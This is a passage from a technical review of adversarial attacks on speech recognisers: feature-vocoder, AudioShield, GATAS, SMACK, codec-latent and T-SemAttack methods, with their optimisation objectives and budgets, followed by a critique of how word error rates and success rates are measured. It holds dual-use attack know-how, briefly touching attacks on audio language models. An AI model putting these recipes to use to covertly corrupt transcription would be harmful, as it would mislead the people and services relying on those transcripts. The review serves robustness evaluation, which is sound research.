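Liao and colleagues tried budgets (ρ) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, where 1.0 allows a perturbation as large as the features themselves. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 made the attack much more effective. Beyond 0.1 the WER continued to rise, but the predicted quality fell substantially. The increase in WER with ρ is reassuring. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for it, since an attack that gets weaker as its budget grows is searching badly.

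Liao and colleagues tested penalty weights (λ) of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. A heavier penalty generally gave better audio but gradually weakened the attack, while a lighter one raised the WER only marginally. They chose λ = 1 as a compromise. This doesn't quite fit their rule of taking the highest error rate among settings whose audio stays above the quality floor, which should favour a lighter penalty if its audio passes. The reported 75.43% may therefore be slightly below the highest WER their rule allows.

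The ablations removed one component at a time. Removing the penalties made the audio worse, as expected, but surprisingly it also lowered the WER. Removing either the jitter penalty or the high-frequency penalty alone also weakened the attack. Liao and colleagues explain that the penalties both restrain the search and guide δ towards changes that the vocoder can render as speech.

A short argument shows what this explanation can and can't cover. Let δ₀ be the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest possible loss L, and let δλ be the one that is best once the penalty counts as well. By definition,

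L(δ₀) ≥ L(δλ)

whatever the penalty is. A perfect search without penalties could never end with a lower loss than a perfect search with them. If the unpenalised attack did worse, either 50 steps were not enough to find its best perturbation, or a higher loss produced fewer word errors. Both are possible. The loss concerns the probability of the correct words, and the WER counts what Whisper actually writes.

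Liao and colleagues' explanation fits the first possibility. The vocoder may respond erratically to inputs far from ordinary speech, so a gradient computed at one point may be a bad guide to the next. Two other findings fit less well. In voice conversion, inconsistent frames made speech harder to recognise, so dropping the jitter penalty might be expected to add errors. In the sweep, lowering λ below 1 slightly strengthened the attack. If removing the penalty altogether weakens it, the WER must peak at some small positive weight, and a very small penalty would then provide nearly all of the guidance.

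Carlini and colleagues advise starting an attack from random points and doubling the number of steps to see whether it has converged. Doing this here would show whether the penalties only made the search faster, which would be the case if the unpenalised attack caught up after 100 or 200 steps. Until someone runs that test, 75.43% is best read as a lower bound on what a feature change of this size can do to Whisper-small.

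Liao and colleagues tested a limited number of recognisers and defences, and leave commercial, streaming and larger multilingual systems to later work. They say automatic scores are not enough to show that a change is imperceptible, and call for larger listening studies. They describe their loudspeaker test as preliminary because it used few speakers, devices and rooms. They also used only one encoder and one vocoder, and say that other choices, or a different quality of reconstruction, could affect both how much damage the attack does and how the audio sounds.

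### What resynthesis costs on its own

The quality of reconstruction matters because the vocoder alters the recording even when the attacker does nothing. The perturbation set is

A(x) = { V(E(x) + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖E(x)‖ }

and the original recording x is in general not a member of it. If ρ is zero, the set contains a single item, V(E(x)), which is the resynthesis control. Its WER is the proper starting point for measuring the attack. The difference between the original recording and the control is the price of the vocoder, and the difference between the control and the adversarial audio is the work of δ.

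Resynthesis alone pushes the SNR below a limit such as 27 dB. El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss found an average SNR of −1.3 dB for clean speech rebuilt from WavLM Base features, and −2.6 dB for speech rebuilt from mel spectrograms.

The closest result to a control in Liao and colleagues' work is the ablation without the attack loss, which gave a WER of 6.6%. It shows, as they intended, that the attack loss causes the errors. But it doesn't isolate the effect of resynthesis, as a plain control would, because the search still adjusted δ to reduce the two penalties. If the vocoder adds hiss or roughness, adjusting δ may have removed some of it, and a plain control would have a higher WER. If reducing the penalties made some consonants less clear, a plain control would have a lower WER. If the penalties were close to zero to begin with, δ hardly changed and the ablation was effectively a plain control.

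Other researchers' results suggest the likely range. Kamper and colleagues used the same encoder and type of vocoder and also scored the output with Whisper-small, but they changed the speaker's voice. Baas and colleagues did the same with the smaller Whisper-base. El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss rebuilt speech without changing the voice, but they used a smaller encoder and the largest Whisper model, and did not report WER for the original recordings.

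| Test | Change to the features | Recogniser | WER, original | WER, after vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, no attack loss | Penalties reduced | Whisper-small | 4.75% | 6.6% |
| Kamper and colleagues, fixed matrix | New voice | Whisper-small | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Kamper and colleagues, nearest neighbours | New voice | Whisper-small | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Baas and colleagues, nearest neighbours | New voice | Whisper-base | 5.96% | 7.36% |
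| El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss, WavLM Base | None | Whisper large-v3 | Not given | 3.06% |

All the tests in the table used recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set, though not the same selection. Where both figures exist, the vocoder and any other changes to the features added between 0.6 and 1.9 points, which is negligible compared with the rise of 70.7 points under attack. Even if the true control for Liao and colleagues' pipeline were 10%, the attack would account for more than 65 points.

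The control matters more when the attack's effect is small. Suppose a feature-vocoder attack raises a recogniser's WER from 5% to 8%. If the vocoder alone added two points, it would explain most of that rise, and the recogniser would have withstood the attack rather well. A tester can't reuse a figure from another pipeline, because the choice of features alone can change the WER by more than a point. With the same vocoder design and recogniser, El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss got a WER of 2.96% from HuBERT features and 4.23% from mel spectrograms. The control has to use the same recordings, encoder layer, vocoder and recogniser as the attack, with δ set to zero and no optimisation.

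A second control would use random perturbations to test whether any change of length 0.1‖q‖, in any direction, would cause errors. The plain control measures only the vocoder's effect. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, and recommend at least 10,000 tries per example. For 999 recordings that would mean about ten million transcriptions, but a few random draws per recording are enough to estimate the average effect. If the random perturbations barely raised the WER, the attack's errors would come from the direction the search found. If they raised it to 50%, a budget of 0.1 would be too loose to count as a small change, and much of the attack's success would come from its size.

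## Other attacks that work through speech features

The feature-vocoder attack tests a recogniser against only one perturbation set, the sounds that one vocoder produces from slightly altered WavLM features. The attack can't slow a sentence down, because it never changes the number of frames. It also can't disguise a live call, because the search needs the whole recording and about ten seconds of computing. Other latent-space attacks, which search the internal representation of a speech generator, autoencoder or codec, overcome some of these limitations.

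### One perturbation for every recording

Jin and colleagues designed their privacy tool, AudioShield, to protect calls from eavesdroppers who transcribe them in bulk. The software alters the speaker's voice and passes it to the calling program through a virtual microphone. To keep up with live speech, it adds one of several universal perturbations, computed in advance, to whatever the speaker says.

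Older universal perturbations for speech were noises added to the waveform, and they had to be loud to work on every recording. AudioShield adds its perturbation in the latent space of VITS, a text-to-speech model that also has an encoder for recorded speech. With E and D now standing for the VITS encoder and decoder, the altered audio is

x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ τ and τ = 0.5

This resembles the feature-vocoder formula, but δ is the same for every x, and the limit applies to each latent number separately. For a long recording, the software repeats δ end to end. Jin and colleagues chose VITS because it handles unfamiliar voices, runs fairly fast and sounds good. Another model, AutoVC, was faster, but its predicted quality score was 2.15 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for VITS.

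To find δ, they picked a target phrase t, such as "open the door", and trained on 500 short LibriSpeech recordings with DeepSpeech 2 as the surrogate model f:

minimise over δ the average of L(f(D(E(x) + δ + n)), t) + λ · (1 − cos(δ, z))

Here n is random noise, which keeps δ from fitting the training recordings too closely, and z is the latent representation of a synthetic voice speaking the phrase. The first term trains δ to make DeepSpeech 2 output "open the door" whatever the speaker said. The second moves δ towards the features of the phrase. Jin and colleagues write that they minimise the cosine similarity, but that would move δ away from the phrase. Their stated aim requires the form given here, so anyone repeating the work should check the sign in their published code.

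To choose a starting point for the search, Jin and colleagues synthesise the phrase several times, encode each version and shrink its latent vectors to about the smallest size at which DeepSpeech 2 still outputs the phrase. The best of these becomes the initial δ, so AudioShield in effect begins by mixing a faint trace of "open the door" into every sentence. In use the attack is untargeted, and any transcript with at least half its characters wrong counts as a success. Steering the attack towards the phrase helps it work on unfamiliar recognisers. The success rate exceeded 75% on all four commercial services, compared with about 55% on two of them without this steering.

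Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee of audio quality. Suppose that the decoder's output never changes by more than a times the change in its input. Then, they show, the probability that no sample changes by more than r is at least

1 − min(1, a²τ / r²)

With τ = 0.5, this expression is zero unless r exceeds 0.71a. Even if a were only 1, the guarantee would begin at changes of 0.71 per sample, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would not protect against audible damage. Sample differences are also a poor measure of resynthesised speech. The predicted quality score is more informative. It was 3.99 for the original recordings, 2.45 at τ = 0.5 and 1.72 at τ = 0.6.

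The AudioShield tests lack a resynthesis control, a run with δ set to zero that would measure the errors VITS introduces by itself. In Jin and colleagues' own tests, most WERs were above 80%, so errors from passing clean speech through VITS could hardly change the conclusion. The control matters more in a later test by Zhang and colleagues, who ran AudioShield at τ = 0.1 on nine recognisers. The average WER rose from 2.5% to 13.9% on recordings of a single English speaker, and from 2.6% to 52.9% on a collection with many speakers. VITS may reproduce some voices worse than others, and running the control on both collections would show how much of the difference comes from the decoder.

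### Blending phonemes with noise

*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) presents GATAS, a method that starts from text instead of a recording. GATAS uses StyleTTS2, a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another) by a vector of 512 numbers. The attacker needs no gradients and sees only the transcripts the recogniser returns.

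Searching all the numbers this way would be hopeless, since a sentence of 30 phonemes has 15,360 of them. GATAS therefore draws one random vector per phoneme, with the same mean and spread as the sentence's own vectors, and searches only for how much of it to mix in:

h′ = (1 − κ) ⊙ h + κ ⊙ h_noise

The original phoneme vectors are h, and κ holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each phoneme. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight multiplies all 512 numbers in its phoneme's vector. If one of those numbers is 2.0 in the original and −1.0 in the noise, a weight of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 1.4. StyleTTS2 then synthesises the sentence from h′, keeping the original timing, intonation and voice.

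The sentence of 30 phonemes now has 30 adjustable numbers, but the perturbation set is also smaller, because each phoneme can move only along a straight line towards its own random vector. A search that finds no errors with one draw of the noise might find some with another, so a tester should try several draws before concluding that the recogniser is robust. A half-and-half blend tends to lie closer to the average phoneme than a real phoneme does, because averaging two independent values with the same spread reduces the spread to 71% of its original value. Towards the far end of the line, little of the original phoneme remains, so the synthetic voice may be saying something else, in which case the recogniser has made no mistake.

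An evolutionary algorithm chooses the weights. It keeps a population of 100 candidates and scores each on the share of the sentence's content words that still appear in the transcript and on how similar the audio is to the unaltered synthetic version, as measured by PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. Candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores go into an archive, and the algorithm recombines and mutates the better ones for up to 100 generations. It stops early once at least half the content words are missing from the transcript and the PESQ score is still about 3.5 or more out of 4.5.

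Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, with 100 short English sentences. The incorrect transcriptions were often close to the original sentences. For example, the model transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs".

They also ran the same search on the waveform, blending the synthetic recording with random noise and keeping the same objectives, population and stopping rule.

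| | Search on phoneme vectors | Search on the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that changed at all | 98% | 99% |
| Characters changed in the transcript | 4.7% | 69.5% |
| Predicted quality score (UTMOS) | 4.47 | 2.11 |
| Average number of queries | 5,067 | 7,039 |
| Average time | 222 seconds | 362 seconds |

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the search space matters more than the algorithm or access to gradients. Their comparison shows that blending in phoneme space produces far cleaner audio than blending in static, but not that waveform attacks must sound bad, because the waveform version could only mix in random noise and couldn't shape it. PGD, which does shape the noise, changed every transcript in the same experiment and scored 4.44 for quality, almost the same as GATAS. The advantage of GATAS is that it needs only transcripts, whereas PGD needed full access to Whisper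 tiny. But its average number of queries is more than three times the highest figure in the 2020 review by Abdullah and colleagues, and a service that limits requests could make the attack impractical.

GATAS generates speech from text, so it can't represent an attacker who tampers with an existing interview or a recorded call. It suits a developer who wants many difficult test sentences, or an attacker who can type what the synthetic voice should say. The proper control is the unaltered StyleTTS2 version of each sentence, since a small recogniser may get some of those wrong too.

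### Changing intonation and rhythm

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) attacks recognisers by changing prosody, which includes pitch contour, rhythm and loudness. It can therefore change how long a syllable lasts, which neither GATAS nor the feature-vocoder attack does deliberately. People vary prosody with emotion while keeping the same words. In "will you tell me why", for example, the word "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in an angry version and 225 in a sad one. A recogniser ought to cope with this sort of variation, so errors it causes would be harder to dismiss as artificial.

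Their speech generator G takes the text t₀, the original recording x₀ and a prosody vector p:

x′ = G(t₀, x₀, p)

The text fixes the words, and features that wav2vec 2.0 extracts from the recording fix the general character of the voice. The attacker changes only p. The length of p can also vary, because a long sentence can contain more changes of pitch and pace than a short one.

SMACK is a targeted attack that sees only the transcript. It begins with a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines prosody vectors, and also inserts and deletes entries to find a suitable length. Once a candidate comes close to the target phrase, the attack fixes the length and estimates a gradient by trial and error:

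g = (1 / σK) · Σₖ L(G(t₀, x₀, p + σuₖ), t) · uₖ

Each uₖ is a random nudge to the prosody vector, σ sets its size, and K is the number of nudges. Suppose p is a single number, σ = 1, and two nudges of +1 and −1 give losses of 5 and 3. The estimate is then (5 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) / 2 = 1. Because it is positive, the loss rises with p, so the attack should lower p. More nudges give a better estimate but require more queries.

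A transcript alone gives little indication of whether the attack is getting closer, and counting changed letters isn't enough. "Book" is two edits away from both "back" and "ok", but it sounds much more like "back", so changes in prosody are more likely to turn it into "back". Yu and colleagues therefore use a loss that combines the letter count with a measure of phoneme similarity, and add a predicted quality score to discourage unnatural speech.

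They report an average success rate of 84.9% against five speech recognisers, including DeepSpeech 2 and CMU Sphinx, and 99.2% on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. These were older systems. When Wilbrand Peña and colleagues adapted SMACK to accept any wrong transcript and ran it on Whisper tiny, every transcript changed, but the predicted quality score was only 2.10, about as low as for speech mixed with static. They suggest that the search needs a target phrase to guide it. They also kept the original search settings, so the result is weak evidence of what a version designed for untargeted attacks could do. It is still unknown whether natural-sounding prosody alone can defeat a current recogniser.

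### Perturbing the latents of a codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound by using an encoder to turn it into latent vectors and a quantiser to replace each vector with codes from a fixed list. A decoder then rebuilds the sound from the codes. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, perturb the latent vectors of the Descript Audio Codec before they reach the quantiser. At that point the vectors still vary smoothly, whereas choosing a code is a discrete step that provides no useful gradient.

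They also avoid a search at attack time by training a generator network that takes the latent vectors and the desired wrong answer and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. Training requires gradients from the target model, but generating each new adversarial example then takes between 3.5 and 6.7 milliseconds. On one-second spoken commands, the generator took 6.7 milliseconds, while Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack took 13 seconds. Unlike AudioShield's δ, the perturbation differs for each recording, so the attack is not universal.

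The generator misled a classifier of 35 spoken commands in 96.6% of cases, and obtained the chosen wrong command in 77.7%. Its success rates for chosen wrong outputs were 97.2% for city sounds, 94.1% for types of location and 99.8% for speaker verification, which checks a claimed identity by voice. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test transcription, and a WER can't be inferred from these rates because picking one label for a short clip is a different task from writing a sentence.

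There are other reasons not to apply these figures elsewhere. The evaluation measures success, accuracy and time, but not how the audio sounds. Each latent number may change by up to 2 and must stay between −5 and 5, but these limits are meant to keep training stable. A speech decoder can produce any word, so the easiest way to make a classifier answer "stop" may be to turn the recording into the word "stop". Without listening tests, this would be counted as a success. The PGD baseline was also weak, since each of its ten steps was as large as the entire budget. The altered vectors also skip the quantiser, so a real codec might round some of the changes away.

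*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) presents CodecAttack, which also perturbs continuous codec latents, but to mislead language models that accept audio. A lossy codec tends to preserve changes in its own latent representation and discard fine changes in the waveform. In a comparison at the same SNR, the perturbations survived compression because of the choice of search space, not the training procedure. Attacks on codec latents are therefore worth including when assessing a recogniser that receives compressed calls, but that test still has to be run on transcripts.

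### Waveform noise with its loss in feature space

T-SemAttack, the method Zhang and colleagues used on the snack sentence, is a boundary case, because it adds ordinary waveform noise but measures its loss on speech features:

minimise over δ: 100 · Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) + 0.001 · M(δ) + 0.1 · ‖δ‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The four feature extractors fₖ are HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, MFCCs and S3Tokenizer, a network that converts speech into discrete tokens for language models. M penalizes noise above the masking threshold, the level below which the speech should hide it. The attack runs for 500 steps. A replication has to start from a small random δ, because at δ = 0 every cosine is at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is zero.

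The loss contains no transcript, so the attacker can process speech in a language they don't understand. Liao and colleagues' attacker needs the correct words to make them improbable. The limit of 8/255, about 0.031 per sample, is loose because it would allow noise 10 dB below speech with an RMS level of 0.1. The penalties kept the average SNR between 16 and 18 dB, still far noisier than Nafez and colleagues' 27 dB.

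The damage grew as the audio passed through S3Tokenizer. The noise was 15% as large as the waveform, but it changed the spectrogram by 77% of its size and the encoder's output by 152%. Nearly all the resulting tokens (99.7%) differed from the originals. A changed token doesn't necessarily change a word, though. In a related test, random noise of the same energy altered 56% of the tokens, but HuBERT's WER under such noise was only about 10%.

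Cosine similarity is also an unreliable measure of an attack's effect. In the last layer of HuBERT, the similarity between clean and attacked speech fell to 0.08, but in Whisper's it fell only to 0.85, even though Whisper's WER exceeded 100%. The geometry described earlier may be the reason. If all of Whisper's vectors share a large offset, they look similar even when the parts that distinguish words have changed. Testers should therefore judge the attack by the transcripts, not by how far the features moved.

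The most informative control shifted the finished noise in time before adding it to the speech. HuBERT's WER was 193% with the noise in its original position and 14% with it shifted, so the sound of the noise matters less than how it lines up with the particular words. AudioShield's universal perturbation can't depend on such alignment, which helps explain why it has to alter the speech so heavily.

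HuBERT is a generous test case, however, since its encoder was one of those the attack used. The same is true of Whisper. Across all nine recognisers, the average WER on the single-speaker recordings was 61%, but without these two it was 41%. (Zhang and colleagues also trained a tokenizer, ROSETok, to resist the attack.)

An older technique uses features in the opposite way. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, three of whom also worked on AudioShield, add a term to existing targeted waveform attacks:

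total loss = original loss + β · (1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)))

Here E is a lower layer of WavLM, and xₜ is a recording of someone speaking the target phrase. T-SemAttack pushes features away from those of the original speech without setting a target for them. Acoustic representation optimisation pulls them towards the features of xₜ, and keeps the usual loss on a surrogate recogniser's transcript.

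The extra term raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on Whisper-large-v3 from 29.5% to 60%, with the SNR unchanged at 8.8 dB. It also raised the rate of another attack, FAAG, from 10.5% to 42%, but the SNR fell from 15 to 13 dB, so louder noise may account for part of that gain.

Results from the two methods seem to conflict over which features to use. Jin, Su and colleagues found that the benefit shrank at deeper layers, and argue that deep features are too specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues rely mostly on deep features and still mislead unfamiliar recognisers. The direction of the change may explain this difference. Almost any loud noise pushes low-level features away from the original, so pushing them away doesn't reliably damage the words. Pulling them towards another sentence gives the attack a specific speech pattern to match. Using several encoders at once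 may also cancel out the quirks of each. Neither group tested both directions at every layer with the same noise limit, which would settle the matter.

### Which attacks to run

T-SemAttack and acoustic representation optimisation only add noise to the recording, as PGD does. To widen the assessment, a tester has to include attacks that produce the adversarial audio in other ways. A tester who can run only one attack besides the feature-vocoder attack might choose it by threat model, using AudioShield for live calls or GATAS for a service that returns only transcripts.

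Whether T-SemAttack or AudioShield takes less computing time depends on the amount of audio. Zhang and colleagues measured 21.8 seconds of computing per second of audio for T-SemAttack. AudioShield took 0.04 seconds once trained, but 87 seconds when they included its training time, spread over the same test recordings. AudioShield would become the faster of the two at about four times that amount of audio.

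| Attack | Search space | Access needed | Per recording or universal | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, feature-vocoder attack | WavLM features | Full access to a surrogate recogniser, correct transcript | Per recording | Whisper models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers |
| Jin and colleagues, AudioShield | VITS latents | Full access to a surrogate recogniser | Universal | Seven recognisers, three voice assistants |
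| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, GATAS | One weight per phoneme in StyleTTS2 | Transcripts from the target, up to 10,000 queries | Per sentence, starting from text | Whisper tiny |
| Yu and colleagues, SMACK | Prosody vector | Transcripts from the target | Per recording | Five recognisers, two speaker-recognition systems |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, codec latents | Descript codec latents before quantisation | Full access to the target during training | Per recording, from one trained generator | Spoken commands, sound classes, speaker verification; no transcription |
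| Zhang and colleagues, T-SemAttack | Waveform samples | Full access to surrogate encoders, no transcript | Per recording | Nine recognisers, four audio language models |
| Jin, Su and colleagues, acoustic representation optimisation | Waveform samples | Full access to a surrogate recogniser and WavLM | Per recording | Two commercial recognisers, Whisper-large-v3 |

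## Measuring how wrong the transcript is

Most researchers reduce the wrong transcripts an attack produces to an average WER. Zhang and colleagues print some transcripts that show how much that average leaves out. In one recording the speaker says "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home", and Whisper gets all ten words right from the clean audio. The table gives Whisper's output for four altered versions. E2E-VGuard is a tool that adds noise to recordings to hinder voice cloning.

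| Alteration | Whisper's transcript | Substitutions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | blooming endlessly around the park she wants to go home | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| E2E-VGuard | roaming endlessly around the park he wants to go home | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| AudioShield | roman did not listen to the wrong that hour she wanted to go home | 5 | 4 | 90% |
| T-SemAttack | and olympics and are on the path to a free world home, then "have fun watching people?" three times | 8 | 14 | 220% (published as 250%) |

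Replacing "roaming" with "blooming" or "she" with "he" gives a word error rate of 10%. A reader would probably spot "blooming" as a mistake, but "he" leaves a sensible sentence about the wrong person. The AudioShield transcript has a word error rate of 90%, yet it still has five of the ten words right, and anyone reading it learns that a woman wanted to go home.

### Error rates above 100%

The published 250% for the last transcript would require 25 errors, but the transcript has 24 words. In the best alignment, two of them match the original, which leaves 8 substitutions and 14 insertions, or 220%. The scoring software would give exactly 250% if it counted each of the three question marks as a word.

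The first twelve words of that transcript give a WER of 100%. Each repetition of "have fun watching people?" then adds four insertions, or 40 points. The second and third repetitions raise the score from 140% to 220% without adding information about how badly Whisper misheard the speaker.

Suppose the correct transcript has N words and the recogniser outputs M. Even if no word matches, the scorer can pair words off as substitutions and count the rest as insertions or deletions, so the number of errors never exceeds the larger of N and M:

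WER ≤ max(1, M/N)

A WER above 100% requires a transcript longer than the speech, because each spoken word can be deleted or substituted only once. The score of a useless transcript therefore depends on its length. Under the same attack, two recognisers transcribed the 25-word snack sentence without mentioning a snack. Qwen3-ASR produced 19 words about a beach and a green map and scored 88%, while VibeVoice-ASR produced 32 words, including "it is going to be fun it is going to be good", and scored 116%.

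Nafez and colleagues report average WERs of up to 171% and describe two ways a WER can exceed 100%. Whisper's decoder builds on its own earlier words, so it can get stuck in a loop or drift into fluent text unrelated to the audio. In their example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train was transcribed as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. That transcript's WER is exactly 100%, because it replaces ten words with seven and so contains no insertions. A transcript can therefore contain invented text even when its WER does not exceed 100%.

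CTC recognisers label each frame separately and don't loop in this way, but they can split words. One turned the Polish word "zbiory" (harvests) into "z biory". This counts as a substitution and an insertion, so the word error rate for that word is 200%. The character error rate (CER) is only 17%, because the only change is a space added to a six-letter word.

Nafez and colleagues illustrate these patterns but don't count how often each occurs. Where the average WER was 171%, the average CER was 85%, and no average CER in their main results reached 90%. Long stretches of invented text would usually push the CER past 100% too, so broken words may explain much of the WER above 100%, possibly even in Whisper. Reporting both rates lets readers make this check.

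The match error rate divides the errors by the errors plus the matched words, so it can't exceed 100%. It is 64% for the AudioShield transcript and 92% for the T-SemAttack one. It is a useful supplement to WER when a few looping transcripts dominate the average, but most published results use WER.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on how wrong a transcript must be for the attack to count as successful. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues count any change in the transcript. Jin and colleagues require a character error rate (CER) of at least 50%. They also exclude recordings for which a commercial service returned nothing or "NA", because they take this to mean that the service had detected an anomaly. Liao and colleagues report average error rates but no success rate.

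The following invented transcripts give very different results under these rules.

| Speaker says | Recogniser outputs | Word errors | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bus to the airport leaves at nine every morning | the same words | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| do not give the patient more than two of these | do now give the patient more than two of these | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| we moved the old piano into the hall last week | we move the gold piano in the hall past week | 4 | 40% | 11% |
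| she will call the bank about the loan on monday | nothing | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| turn left at the lights | "thank you for watching" three times | 12 | 240% | over 190% |

If any change counts as a success, the attack succeeded on four of five recordings, or 80%. Jin and colleagues' rule excludes the empty transcript, and only the sentence about the lights passes the threshold, so the success rate is one in four, or 25%. The average WER is 60% or 78%, depending on how the tester calculates it.

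The right rule depends on the attacker's goal. Counting any change to the transcript suits a developer looking for faults, while a high threshold suits a privacy tool that has to hide most of what was said. Even a threshold of 50% of characters may be too low for privacy if the remaining words reveal the meaning, as they did in the park sentence.

The choice between average WER and success rate can also change which attack looks stronger. On one commercial service, Jin and colleagues compared AudioShield with AdvDDoS, an earlier universal attack that adds noise to the waveform. AdvDDoS had a higher average WER (101% versus 88%) but a lower success rate (64% versus 81%). It evidently caused extreme errors in some transcripts but left more of the others largely readable than AudioShield did.

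Jin and colleagues left out empty transcripts, which made little difference because they had only a few. Doing the same when assessing the muting attack would remove nearly all of its successes from the calculation, so a tester should count empty transcripts separately.

At the other extreme, GATAS has a 98% success rate but an average character distance of only 0.047. For a sentence as long as "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs", which has 37 characters including spaces, that is fewer than two changed characters. The GATAS search is meant to remove half the content words, but a search that removes fewer still counts as a success if the transcript changed at all. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues note that this raises the success rate at the end of the search.

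The two figures are also hard to reconcile with the search's target. The sugar sentence has four content words, and losing two of them means changing at least two characters, a change of more than 5%. Either many runs fell short of the target, or the character distance is on a different scale from CER. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also count a small change in the transcript as a strength of their method, whereas Jin and colleagues and Liao and colleagues want a high error rate, so comparing the numbers requires checking which direction counts as better.

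### Averaging over recordings

The corpus-level WER pools all the recordings by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of spoken words. For the invented set it is 27/45, or 60%. The sentence-level mean averages the five separate WERs and comes to 78%. If N is the number of words in a recording, the two are related by

corpus-level WER = mean WER + Cov(N, WER) / mean N

The covariance is negative when short recordings have higher error rates than long ones. In the invented set it is −1.62, with WER written as a fraction. Dividing this by the mean length of 9 words gives a difference of −0.18, which is the 18 points.

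The gap can be nearly as large in practice. Xie and colleagues report a corpus-level WER of 35.6% and a sentence-level mean of 49.6% for the attack that uses a language model to predict upcoming speech. The attack disturbs a fixed three-second stretch, which takes up more of a short recording than a long one, so short recordings probably have higher error rates. If two papers evaluated this same attack but each reported a different one of these measures, their results would differ by 14 points.

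Corpus-level WER is the better headline figure because a two-word recording can't outweigh a long one, but it is still sensitive to loops. Removing the sentence about the lights from the invented set lowers it from 60% to 38%. The median WER, 40%, is less affected by loops. A plot of how many recordings exceed each level of WER shows whether the damage is widespread or confined to a few recordings.

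### Normalising the text

Before counting errors, scoring software usually normalises both texts, for example by converting capitals to lower case, removing punctuation, expanding contractions and writing numbers in one style. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "one season, they might do well", and a service returns "1 season they might do well". The service recognised every word correctly. Without normalisation, the "1" and the missing comma make two of the six words wrong, for a WER of 33%, and the attack would be recorded as successful under a rule that counts any change.

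Normalisation can also introduce mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' correct transcript of the snack sentence, "a room's acoustics" has become "a room is acoustics", evidently because the software expanded the possessive as if it were a contraction. This adds a word to N. If a recogniser outputs "a woman's acoustics", as VibeVoice-ASR seems to have done under AudioShield, the same expansion adds a matching "is" that counts as a correct word. Removing apostrophes instead can hide real errors, because it makes "we're" and "were" identical.

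No set of rules avoids every such case, so the tester should apply the same published normaliser to the correct transcripts, the clean outputs and the attacked outputs. For CER, the tester should also state whether spaces count, because if they don't, "z biory" contains no error. Comparisons between languages need further care.

### Scoring the meaning

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues guide their search with a simple measure of content, SetOverlap:

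SetOverlap = |W(correct) ∩ W(transcript)| / |W(correct)|

W(text) is the set of words left after removing function words such as "the" and "on" and reducing the others to their base forms, so "wants" and "wanted" both become "want". The park sentence has seven of these words: roam, endlessly, around, park, want, go and home. The AudioShield transcript keeps the last three, which gives 3/7, or 43%. This matches what a reader would take from the sentence better than the 90% WER does.

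However, SetOverlap misses some serious errors. Standard lists of function words include "he", "she" and "not". The transcript with "he" for "she" therefore scores 100%, as does the invented transcript in which a nurse is told to "now give" a patient more than two tablets. The measure also ignores word order and anything the recogniser adds, so a perfect transcript followed by a page of invented text would score 100%.

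Another approach is to have a language model turn each transcript into a vector, called a sentence embedding, and measure the distance between vectors. The results can differ sharply from those of counting wrong characters.

| Method | Character distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 0.047 | 0.439 |
| PGD | 0.157 | 0.870 |
| SMACK, adapted to accept any wrong transcript | 0.191 | 0.806 |
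| Blending with random noise | 0.695 | 0.908 |

PGD changed far fewer characters than blending with noise did, but by this measure it changed the meaning nearly as much. It changed fewer characters than SMACK did but changed the meaning more. The distance has no natural unit, so 0.439 is hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, a tester can compute the average distance between unrelated sentences in the same test set, and between the correct and clean transcripts.

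Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a later task, question answering. Four audio language models answered questions about 100 recordings, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the answers. The average grade fell from 7.58 on clean recordings to 5.48 under T-SemAttack. The grade is closer to what a user cares about, but it also depends on how well the models answer questions and how consistently the judge grades. Xie and colleagues point out that language models used as evaluators can be inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

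For high-stakes uses, a more direct check is to mark critical words, such as names, numbers, doses and negations, in each correct transcript before the test, then report how many the system still transcribes correctly. In the invented set, "not" would be marked.

### How certain the figures are

In the GATAS experiment, all four methods succeeded on at least 98 of the 100 sentences. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 93% to 99% for 98 successes and from about 96% to 100% for 100 successes, so differences of one or two sentences are too small to rank the methods.

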